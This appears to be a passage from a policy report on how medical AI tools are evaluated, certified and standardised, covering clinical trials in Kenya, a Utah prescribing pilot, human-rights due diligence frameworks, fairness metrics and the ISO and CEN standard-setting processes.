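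Those rates depend on what the raters counted as an error, and two physicians reading the same notes agreed only moderately better than chance. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. When OpenAI's models did the rating, the reduction in treatment errors looked larger, at 19% to 22%. The researchers suggest this may be because clinicians had been writing notes to satisfy one language model and another was now rating them.

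Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover faster. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Whether patients sought treatment elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those whose clinicians had prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they were content to have been given something.

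*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better notes mean fewer failed treatments. It reports a randomised trial at Penda with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 in the control group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, so the trial does not show whether the tool helped.

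The same trial found clear gains in the records. Clinicians with the tool had 1.7 times the odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan, but they prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs no more accurately. A seller could cite this trial as proof of efficacy if it had promised better documentation, but not if it had promised healthier patients.

Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions might have required more than 100,000 patients, because such events are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues therefore do not settle which outcome suits a general-purpose tool in such a broad field. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that the most important outcomes, such as deaths, have many causes, while those easiest to attribute to the tool, such as the quality of a note, matter less.

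A convenient measure can also miss harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of AI Consult. The tool's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, so it would have earned almost full marks under a standard that measured only that agreement. But 115 of its responses (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 of these appeared at least in part in the clinician's final notes. The reviewers found no patient who was harmed as a result.

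### Trials of old models

Even the trial published in June 2026 tested GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). Testing an older model is typical. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, of which only 84 (0.7%) were randomised trials. Among the trials that named a model, the median trial tested one released 21 months before publication, and 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updated.

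The 22 trials that named a model family still in development were about as up to date as other kinds of study, so slow trials do not seem to explain the gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that researchers are choosing old models, and could instead name the newest one when they register a trial or treat the model as a replaceable part. The sample is small, and the gap may be partly an artefact, because the map puts papers that mention "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5. A trial that gave only the brand name could therefore appear to have used an older model than it did. Half the randomised trials did not specify a version, which is a serious fault in itself, because readers cannot tell which product the results support.

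*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran in Google's health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two AI agents designed to help patients prepare for an appointment. Because every group had an AI, the study can show whether the special design adds anything, but not whether patients are better off than with a list of questions on paper.

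### A product profile for a triage assistant

WHO suggests target product profiles, which would let a government start from a need instead of a model, especially where it expects to buy AI tools for its own health system. Health agencies already write such profiles for vaccines and diagnostic tests, and often give both a minimum and an ideal value for each property. Before it spends money on a trial, a company can then see what it has to prove.

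Triage, for example, means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and a tool can get this wrong in two directions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, points out that overly relaxed advice delays care, while overly cautious advice sends people to crowded emergency departments. When a user writes only "I feel dizzy", the benchmark expects the model to ask for the missing facts and add brief safety advice.

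Every number in the following draft is illustrative. A real profile would need clinicians, patients and local data to set them.

| Property | Illustrative minimum |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults describe new symptoms in their own words and get one of four answers: emergency care now, a doctor today, a routine appointment, or self-care |
| Emergencies | At least 95% of users with an emergency decide to seek emergency care |
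| False alarms | No more than 5% of users without an emergency decide to seek emergency care |
| Benefit | Users choose the right level of care at least 10 percentage points more often than people using their usual sources |
| Vague first messages | The assistant asks about danger signs before it reassures the user in at least 95% of cases |
| Equal performance | No language or age group falls more than 3 points below the overall result |
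| Version | The results apply only to the tested model, instructions and interface |

The first three numerical rows measure what users decide, because the models' answers looked misleadingly good in Bean's study. The benefit row requires a control group because otherwise a company could advertise that 70% of its users chose the right care when 75% would have done so without the model.

Because emergencies are rare, even a low false-alarm limit allows many needless hospital visits. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency. A tool that just meets the profile would send 19 of them to hospital, along with 49 people who don't need to go. If the limit were 20%, it would send 196 people needlessly, about ten for each emergency it caught. An overcrowded hospital could not accept that many, though one with empty beds might.

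The profile should also include test conditions, because a company could otherwise pick whichever test format gave it the best score. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health advised waiting for an assessment within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, another 2026 paper, attributes part of the measured failure to the test format.

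### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A government can also let a company start small and demand evidence as use grows. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026) described three stages of review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

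The short list of treatments makes efficacy much easier to judge. Other companies have already tested the treatments, so Nolla has to show only that its system picks a suitable one and recognises patients who need something else. Mistakes also usually do limited harm, which is a reason to try such a system with acne cream before blood thinners.

Each stage gives the state more evidence before it removes a safeguard, but that evidence is limited. A hundred prescriptions without a serious error are still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. Physicians who see the system's choice first may be inclined to approve it, so their reviews would be more informative if they sometimes chose a treatment before seeing the system's. Physicians also judge whether a prescription is reasonable, not whether it clears up the patient's acne. To find that out, someone has to follow the patients for a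 few months and compare them with people who saw a doctor. A stricter scheme would tie each step to a maximum error rate as well as a number of patients.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for 12 months, and only for the activities in Nolla's proposal. The agreement is explicitly not an endorsement, and Nolla may not advertise it as one. Nolla's terms of service can't exclude the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. If the pilot goes well, the state will have evidence about Nolla's acne service, but very little about how the underlying model would handle a rash that turned out to be something other than acne.

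### Certify the model or each use?

A single certificate for company A's model would be efficient, because an assessor could check once how often the model invents facts or misreads a scan, and the result would help every firm that builds on it. Some of the evidence is available only from A. WHO reports that several of the largest technology companies lobbied officials to drop the evaluation of general models and examine only risky applications. It warns that this would let the companies with the most knowledge and resources escape responsibility.

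But the Penda studies show that a certificate for the model would miss a lot. An assessor who had tested GPT-4o alone could not have predicted how much treatment errors would fall, either at first or later. In the first month of the 2025 rollout, they fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then fixed slow responses, coached clinicians and told them how their use of the alerts compared with their colleagues'. In the following weeks the reduction was 13%, although the model was still GPT-4o.

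Certifying each use would take into account the instructions, the screen design and the training of staff, but it would be slow and expensive. If 200 firms build medical tools on A's model and A replaces the model twice a year, assessors would have 400 new combinations to certify each year. Some products have no fixed version to certify. Hua and colleagues, for example, tested OpenAI's model under the name "chat-latest", which refers to whichever version the company currently offers.

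Regulators can combine the two approaches. A would give the regulator a file on the model's known weaknesses and test results, and B would refer to that file while proving the benefit of its own product. When A changed the model, B would repeat a short test agreed in advance and run a new trial only if the results had shifted. This fits WHO's view that both companies should meet the requirements when a provider adapts a model for medicine with the developer's agreement. WHO also thinks the provider's burden should grow the further its product departs from the original. It did not decide whether every general model needs an assessment regardless of use, and worried that such a rule might entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

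Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain would still have little protection. The model's file might record that it often misses heart attacks, but nobody would have claimed that it could detect them, so there would be no efficacy claim to test. Regulators could treat a use as intended once the developer knows that large numbers of people rely on it, regardless of the terms of service. The developer might then block all health questions. That would prevent some bad advice but also turn away people who have no doctor to ask. A regulator would need to know how well those people manage without the chatbot before calling the result an improvement.

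## Can human-rights duties be written so that an assessor can check them?

The draft profile for a triage assistant allowed no language or age group to fall more than 3 points below the overall result. That limit let a laboratory measure part of the human right to equal treatment. Other rights are harder to measure. Test scores can't reveal that consent was missing, as it was with the X-ray model, or show whether anyone will listen to a person whom a model has harmed. Human-rights law also mostly binds governments, so people writing a standard for companies must first work out what a company owes.

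### What companies owe

If a patient's photographs leak from a company's server, she usually can't sue the company under a human-rights treaty. Her state has to protect her by passing privacy laws, investigating breaches and punishing those responsible.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give companies a separate responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even if the local government does not enforce them. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in June 2011, but they explicitly create no new obligations in international law. Like voluntary standards, they become binding only through a law or contract. They encourage states to promote respect for human rights through the terms of public purchases.

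A company needs a public commitment from its top management, a process of human-rights due diligence, and a way to put right any harm it causes or contributes to. Due diligence means finding out how the company affects people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked and reporting the results. Unlike ordinary risk management, it requires the company to consider the risk to the people affected, including those who will never sue or complain to the press. A company can't offset a violation by doing good elsewhere, for example by funding a clinic to make up for leaked photographs.

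### Due diligence for one product

Suppose company B builds an intake assistant on company A's model and sells it to a public hospital in Lisbon. Patients who arrive at the emergency department describe their symptoms in any language, by voice or text, and can add a photograph. The assistant then suggests how soon a nurse should see them.

B first has to find out whom the assistant could harm. Under the United Nations principles, companies should consult those people directly where possible, taking account of language barriers, and repeat the assessment before major changes. Nepali speakers might tell B that the assistant misinterprets their descriptions of pain. Undocumented migrants might say that they would avoid the hospital if it kept recordings of their voices. B's accuracy tests would not detect this avoidance, because the test data would not include people who stayed away.

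B probably can't fix everything at once, so it ranks the harms. Under the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a company considers how grave each harm is, how many people it reaches, whether anyone can undo it and how likely it is. A missed heart attack may affect one patient but can be fatal, while a clumsy translation that adds ten minutes to the wait may affect thousands and do little damage. B can start with the missed heart attacks as long as it can explain its ranking and later returns to the translations.

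B's duties also depend on how closely it is involved in a harm. A company that causes a harm should stop and repair it. One that contributes to a harm should end its contribution, repair its share and press the others involved to act. One that has only a business link to the harm should use whatever influence it has. The OECD gives the example of a firm that trains a skin-cancer detector on images bought from a supplier whose workers label graphic pictures without psychological support. The firm is only linked to that harm at first, but it may come to contribute if it keeps buying and does nothing.

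B could face the same problem if A's contractors mistreat the people who label training data. B would have little influence over A, and the OECD acknowledges that a customer may be unable to leave its supplier because so few companies develop general-purpose models. Such a customer should keep monitoring the supplier and may want to explain publicly why it stays.

B can now change the product. It might send anyone who mentions chest pain straight to a nurse, delete photographs after each visit and let patients decline to use the assistant. It then tracks missed emergencies by language, along with complaints and refusals, and publishes the results. If the assistant has already harmed someone, B aims to restore that person as far as possible to the situation they would have been in without the harm, for example through treatment or compensation.

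An assessor can check most of this from dated records, such as consultation notes, the ranking and the reasons for it, the design changes and the outcome of each complaint. It is harder to judge whether B consulted the right people or ranked the harms sensibly. The OECD describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement", so a company with serious unsolved problems can still be following the guidance.

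### Five ways to make the duties more specific

The OECD published its guidance on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It is voluntary and aimed at multinationals that supply, build, finance or use AI. Each step comes with practical examples, but the OECD states that these are not an exhaustive checklist and that some will not suit every company. An assessor therefore can't fail B just for skipping an example. OECD Watch, a civil-society network, regretted in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the final text leaves out many of AI's risks to people and the environment, but it still considers the guidance useful.

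An assessor would need to see how a company vets its customers as well as test its product, as one of the OECD's scenarios shows. A firm designs software that monitors workers' mood and complaints, and sells it to an employer with a record of unlawful union busting, which uses it to find and dismiss organisers. The OECD considers the seller a contributor to that abuse because the harm was foreseeable from both the software's design and the customer's record. It doesn't consider the seller a contributor if a university obtains the same software for research and then secretly monitors its own staff.

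The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, so it can bind states. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three.

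Once in force, the treaty would still let each state choose how to apply its principles to private companies. A state can apply them directly, as Norway has said it will, or take other measures that serve the same purpose, as Ukraine has chosen to do. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. An assessor visiting B would therefore work from national or EU law and rarely need to consult the treaty.

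The Council of Europe also has a voluntary method for assessing AI systems, HUDERIA, which its AI committee adopted in November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe’s Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology*. The user first examines a system's purpose, design and setting to determine whether it poses significant risks. If it does, the user consults the people affected, assesses the harms in detail, writes a plan to reduce them, and reviews all of this as the system or its surroundings change. Member governments approved materials for the first stage in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026).

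The early sorting keeps the method from overburdening makers of low-risk systems, as the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page explains. It is also the easiest step to get wrong. If B decides that its intake assistant is low-risk, B may never reach the later stages and its paperwork will still look complete, so an assessor should start with that decision.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organizations to assess effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk AI systems, including those for emergency triage. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The Lisbon hospital would have to assess the intake assistant, but A and B would not, although they know far more about how the model works. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but that year the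 EU moved to postpone it to December 2027.

The hospital has to describe how and how often it will use the assistant, who is likely to be affected, what specific risks they face, how humans will oversee the assistant, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies a public authority of the results, but the authority does not have to approve them before the hospital starts using the assistant. Article 27 also doesn't require the hospital to consult patients, although consultation is central to both HUDERIA and the UN principles.

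In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on impact assessment for AI systems. It explains when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it, and what to record about the data, the model, the people affected and foreseeable misuse. It contains recommendations but no requirements, so nobody can certify a company against it. A company can still use it for the impact assessment that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires.

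| Instrument | Whom it binds | What an assessor would look at |
|---|---|---|
| OECD guidance | Nobody | Records of each step, from customer checks to remedies |
| Framework Convention | States that ratify it, once it is in force | The laws through which a state applies it to companies |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | The initial sorting, evidence of consultation, and whether the company carried out its plan |
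| EU fundamental-rights impact assessment | Deployers that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers | Whether the assessment came before first use, covers every required item and matches actual use |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Whether someone with authority approved the assessment and updated it after changes |

### Testing a maximum gap

None of these instruments limits how much worse a system may work for one group than for another. Suppose a standard did, by requiring that the share of emergencies the intake assistant misses differ by no more than 5 percentage points between any two languages.

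A tester runs 500 emergency cases in Portuguese and 500 equivalent cases in Nepali. The assistant misses 20 of the Portuguese cases (4%) and 35 of the Nepali ones (7%). The measured gap of 3 points is below the 5-point limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points, so the true gap could be above it. B passes if the limit applies only to the measured gap, and fails if the standard requires the whole interval to lie below 5 points. With about 1,000 cases in each language and the same error rates, B would just pass the stricter rule. The drafters have to choose whether to apply the limit to the measured gap, which leaves patients with the risk of an unlucky sample, or to the whole interval, which leaves the company with that risk.

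Testing every combination of characteristics can require too many cases. Ten languages, three ranges of skin tone and two sexes make 60 combinations, so testing 1,000 emergencies for each would take 60,000 cases. A tester could examine each characteristic separately, but might then miss a fault that affects only, say, Nepali-speaking women with dark skin.

B could comply with a gap rule by making the Portuguese version worse, so the standard also needs a maximum error rate for every group. It has to specify whether the gap is a difference or a ratio. If the assistant misses 1% of emergencies in one language and 5% in another, it stays within a 5-point limit although the second group faces five times the risk.

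Photographs raise a deeper difficulty, because there is more than one way to treat groups equally. Suppose another of B's tools checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer that is much rarer in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. The tool catches 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 10% of harmless moles in both groups. The prevalence figures below are invented.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
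|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with melanoma | 100 | 10 |
| Melanomas flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that a flag is correct | 50% | 8% |

The error rates are identical, but a flag is right half the time for one group and about one time in twelve for the other, so many more patients with darker skin would have a biopsy for each cancer found. B could require stronger evidence before flagging a mole on darker skin. Each flag would then be more reliable, but the tool would miss more of those patients' cancers. Better software would reduce this conflict but not remove it. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, that an imperfect test cannot have the same rate of missed cases, rate of false alarms and reliability of flags for two groups when the condition is more common in one of them.

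A laboratory can measure all three quantities, but it can't tell B which one equal treatment requires. For melanoma, most doctors would probably care more about missed cancers than unnecessary biopsies. For software that flags benefit claimants for fraud investigations, false accusations might matter more than missed fraud.

Whether a gap is lawful also depends on its justification. Under EU law, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage can be discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court might accept a 3-point gap if the hospital had no better way to serve Nepali speakers, and reject the same gap if a telephone interpreter was available for a few euros a call. An assessor who had only a test report would not know whether an interpreter was available.

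### Should private committees decide?

Whoever chooses the 5-point limit decides how much extra danger Nepali speakers must accept. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) raised this problem. It argued that much of the real rule-making under the Act would take place in CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. The Act leaves many of its requirements vague, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply, so most companies will treat the standard as the rule. Voters cannot remove the people who wrote the standard, and the European Parliament cannot veto it.

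In its 2023 report on technical standard-setting for new digital technologies, the UN human rights office found that technical standards can affect people's rights in ways their authors don't consider, and that the cost, time and expertise needed to take part keep many civil-society groups out. The office wanted standards organisations to make their work more open and bring in human-rights expertise.

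One reply is to narrow what the committees decide. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that general AI standards can specify methods, records and types of evidence, but can't set error limits that suit every field. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave the limits to sector profiles. A profile for clinical triage might set a minimum share of emergencies the system must catch, and require its stated confidence to be equally trustworthy across demographic groups.

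This division of labour would keep a general AI committee from setting medical limits, but another committee might set them in the medical profile. It would be better for a parliament or health ministry to set the 5-point limit after a public debate, and for a standards committee to specify how to measure the gap. The standards committee would still make some choices that affect rights, such as how to group skin tones, so it should publish its reasons.

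Courts could also correct a bad standard, because the presumption can be rebutted and a judge can find that B discriminated even though its product passed every test. But for that to happen, a patient must suspect discrimination, be able to obtain the error rates and be able to afford to sue. Most patients will never learn how the assistant treats speakers of other languages. Publishing the results by group would make legal challenges more realistic.

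The other reply is to bring more people into the committees. The European committee on AI standards has a task group on inclusiveness, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat for its newsletter. The public can comment on each European standard before it is adopted. But ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) shows that taking part is hard. Two drafts, on risk management and quality management, had together drawn more than 2,400 comments, and the committee's projects were confidential while under way.

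In the same issue, a proposed technical report on assessing effects on EU fundamental rights was still awaiting approval as a preliminary project. The committee would schedule it and several other projects after the standards requested by the European Commission. A union or patients' group can therefore gain a seat on the committee and still have to wait for work on the subject it came for. Wider participation is useful because patients may notice harms that engineers miss, but it doesn't give a committee the authority to decide how much inequality the law permits.

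### Do impact assessments change what companies do?

There is little direct evidence on whether human-rights impact assessments by AI companies change what happens to the people affected. No well-known study compares these outcomes between similar companies that did and did not carry out assessments. Such a study would be hard to run because companies that volunteer for an assessment probably differ from the rest, and many assessments stay private.

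Outside pressure can lead companies to publish AI principles. The OECD describes a campaign in which investors approached 44 of the 150 companies in a digital-inclusion ranking, focusing on those without public AI principles. It credits the campaign with helping to get 14 more companies to announce principles, which brought the total to 47 of the 150, or 31%. The figures don't show whether any of the 14 changed a product.

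Facebook's record in Myanmar shows how hard it is to identify an assessment's effect. In 2018 the company published an independent assessment of its impact on human rights there, more than a year after the army began its campaign against the Rohingya minority. Facebook hired many more Burmese-speaking content reviewers that year, but it had promised to do so before the assessment appeared, when journalists and UN investigators were already criticising the company. The assessment may therefore have added little.

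The evidence is stronger for published tests of products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women, respectively.

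With only five companies, other explanations are possible, and the three may have tuned their software to a test they knew. A better score also doesn't show that anyone should use software to guess people's gender, which is the kind of question an impact assessment should raise. But the contrast is a good reason to require B to publish its error rates by language and skin tone, in addition to any assessment the hospital files.

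## Who writes AI standards, and how is one adopted?

Several bodies write AI standards, including the European committee that unions and patients' groups struggle to influence. The main international one is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Its members are countries, each represented by a national standards body such as Britain's BSI or Germany's DIN. Companies have no vote of their own, but they can send experts through the national bodies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 among the groups the company takes part in.

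### One document through SC 42

SC 42 is drafting ISO/IEC 42007 with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The document gives guidance to people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Such a scheme might specify what evidence a certifier must collect about company B's discharge-letter tool.

A document like this starts as a proposal, usually from a national body. SC 42's participating members, the countries that have signed up for active work, then vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five must promise to send experts, so that approved work has people to do it.

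The experts write a working draft without a formal vote. When they think it is ready, they circulate it as a committee draft, and the national bodies send comments that the experts have to answer. ISO requires consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. One country can't veto a draft, but a few that keep objecting can force another round of revision and comments.

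The next stage is the enquiry, when all of ISO's and IEC's national members can vote on the draft for 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons. ISO/IEC 42007 reached this stage in 2026. National bodies could send comments until 3 November, according to *International Standards on AI*, a list kept by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML).

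The second threshold can defeat a draft that meets the first. Suppose 30 participating members vote and 21 of them are in favour, which is 70% and enough. Ten other countries also vote, and two of them are against. The draft then has 11 negative votes out of 40, or 27.5%, so it fails. If one of those two countries had voted in favour, the draft would have passed. Each country has one vote whatever its size, so a country with no AI industry can count for as much as the United States or China.

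If the drafters then change anything technical, the members vote once more on a final text, which they can only accept or reject. Otherwise ISO and IEC publish the standard. The process usually takes about three years, so if company A releases two models a year, it will have released about six by the time a standard proposed today comes out. SC 42 can move faster with a technical specification, such as the one on measuring classifiers (ISO/IEC TS 4213), because it skips the enquiry and only the committee's own members have to approve it.

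### Why trade law gives these documents weight

ISO can't make governments use its standards, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits when WTO members can ignore them. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a technical regulation must use relevant international standards as a basis for it, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or safety. A regulation that follows the international standard is presumed under Article 2.5 not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

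Suppose SC 42 published a method for testing dose errors in medical software, and Brazil then required a different test that only Brazilian laboratories could run. Another country could complain to the WTO, but it would have to show that the SC 42 method would achieve Brazil's aim. In 2002, Peru won a dispute with the EU by showing this for an international food standard. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" on tinned fish for a single species, while the standard let sellers of other species use the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The EU then changed its rule.

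A government that loses a vote in SC 42 may therefore later have to justify departing from the text. This is a good reason to send experts early, and it helps explain why European standards bodies usually build on ISO and IEC documents (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, *Standard Setting*).

Three things weaken the rule for AI. The agreement covers products, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, which falls under separate, looser WTO rules. The rule also applies only to relevant standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company runs itself, so it would do little to stop Brazil from setting a maximum rate of dose errors. Finally, the WTO has had no working appeals body since late 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall it by appealing.

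### EN 18286 and the European route

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and a similar one between CENELEC and IEC, CEN and CENELEC can refer to an international standard or adopt it whole. They adopted the whole of ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms. National bodies must then adopt the European text and withdraw any standard of their own that conflicts with it.

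Pouget and colleagues describe six steps for adopting a standard that supports an EU law. The Commission requests the standard, the committee drafts it, national bodies comment and vote in an enquiry, they vote again on the revised text, CEN and CENELEC publish it, and the Commission assesses it. The final vote takes account of each country's population, unlike ISO's. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity only after that citation.

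EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete this route. When the European Commission asked for it, SC 42 had almost finished ISO/IEC 42001. But the Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the Act's requirements. Company A could earn its ISO certificate using its own criteria for acceptable risk. Article 17 of the Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written procedures for complying with the law, including procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

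| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| October 2025 | JTC 21 has a full draft for the enquiry |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, almost three years and five months after the request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) had advertised the presumption of conformity in July, before companies could rely on it. Although the AI Act is not British law, BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, and its experts helped lead the drafting.

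CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". Company B, whose intake assistant for emergency departments is a high-risk system, can now build its quality management around an official text, but that text sets no limit on missed emergencies. B must also meet the Act's separate requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and JTC 21 has not finished the standards for these.

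### Why the European standards came late

The timetable partly explains the delay. The Commission made its request more than a year before the final AI Act appeared in July 2024, so JTC 21 spent that time drafting standards for a law that was still changing. Pouget and colleagues add that European standards bodies usually accept requests even when they doubt the deadline, and that missing it has no automatic consequences. CEN and CENELEC also had trouble delivering standards on time for medical devices and radio equipment.

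Most of the experts who write the standards are volunteers. CEN and CENELEC don't pay them, so they usually work on their employer's time or on evenings and weekends. The Commission offers some support, including through StandICT.eu, a programme for digital standards in general that has given more than €7 million to more than 900 experts. That averages roughly €7,800 each, which would cover some travel but not a year's work.

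These volunteers then have to reconcile comments from countries that want opposite changes. They can reject a comment, but the country that sent it may vote against the final text. Or they can drop the disputed passage, but the standard may no longer cover everything the Commission asked for. With thousands of comments on just two drafts, either choice takes a long time.

AI is also harder to standardize than most subjects. Bisconti and Galisai explain that standards normally rely on a stable method that independent laboratories can repeat with the same result. Because an AI system's answers vary, they propose redefining reproducibility as a stable measured property, such as an error rate that stays within a stated range across repeated runs. JTC 21 had to agree on such definitions before it could write requirements that depend on them. Food-safety committees can use decades of laboratory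 experience to set a maximum lead content, but nobody has that much experience with AI products.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let drafts skip the final vote after a successful enquiry, to speed up the process, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are late, but by mid-2025 it had given no public sign that it would.

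The EU instead postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) names the late standards as one reason that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. A committee with no power to amend the Act therefore helped to delay it by at least a year. The workload and the immature methods are enough to explain why the standards were late, but companies that dislike a future law could be tempted to slow down its standards.

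### No harmonised standard for general-purpose models

The Commission's request covers ten areas for high-risk systems: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. By October 2026 only EN 18286 had become a harmonised standard, and JTC 21 was still working on the rest.

There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The Commission had not even requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code doesn't give them the presumption of conformity. Even if Company A signs the Code and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its organisation, it can't claim that its model meets a harmonised standard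 under the AI Act. Some developers of these models have begun to write their own documents.

### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026. Appia plans to turn existing international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. Its backers include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its planned output includes test criteria, guidelines for evaluators and a classification of AI components, according to *Google, Microsoft et OpenAI soutiennent l'initiative « Appia AI Standards »*, on the French site Developpez.

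When a standard requires only "adequate" testing, each assessor has to decide what counts as adequate. If they all decide differently, a developer with 200 firms building on its model has to produce new evidence for each firm. With shared criteria, the developer could test once and give every firm the same file. OpenAI gives a similar reason for helping to found Appia, and hopes that national institutions will come to trust each other's assessments.

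Appia sits under the Joint Development Foundation, which has turned industry documents into international standards before. ISO and IEC let approved organisations submit a finished specification straight to the enquiry ballot. SPDX, a format for listing software components, took this route and became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. If Appia did the same, the companies would draft the standard at their own pace and countries would still vote on it. However, countries would see the text late, when they would find it harder to rewrite than to reject.

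### A self-regulator for frontier AI

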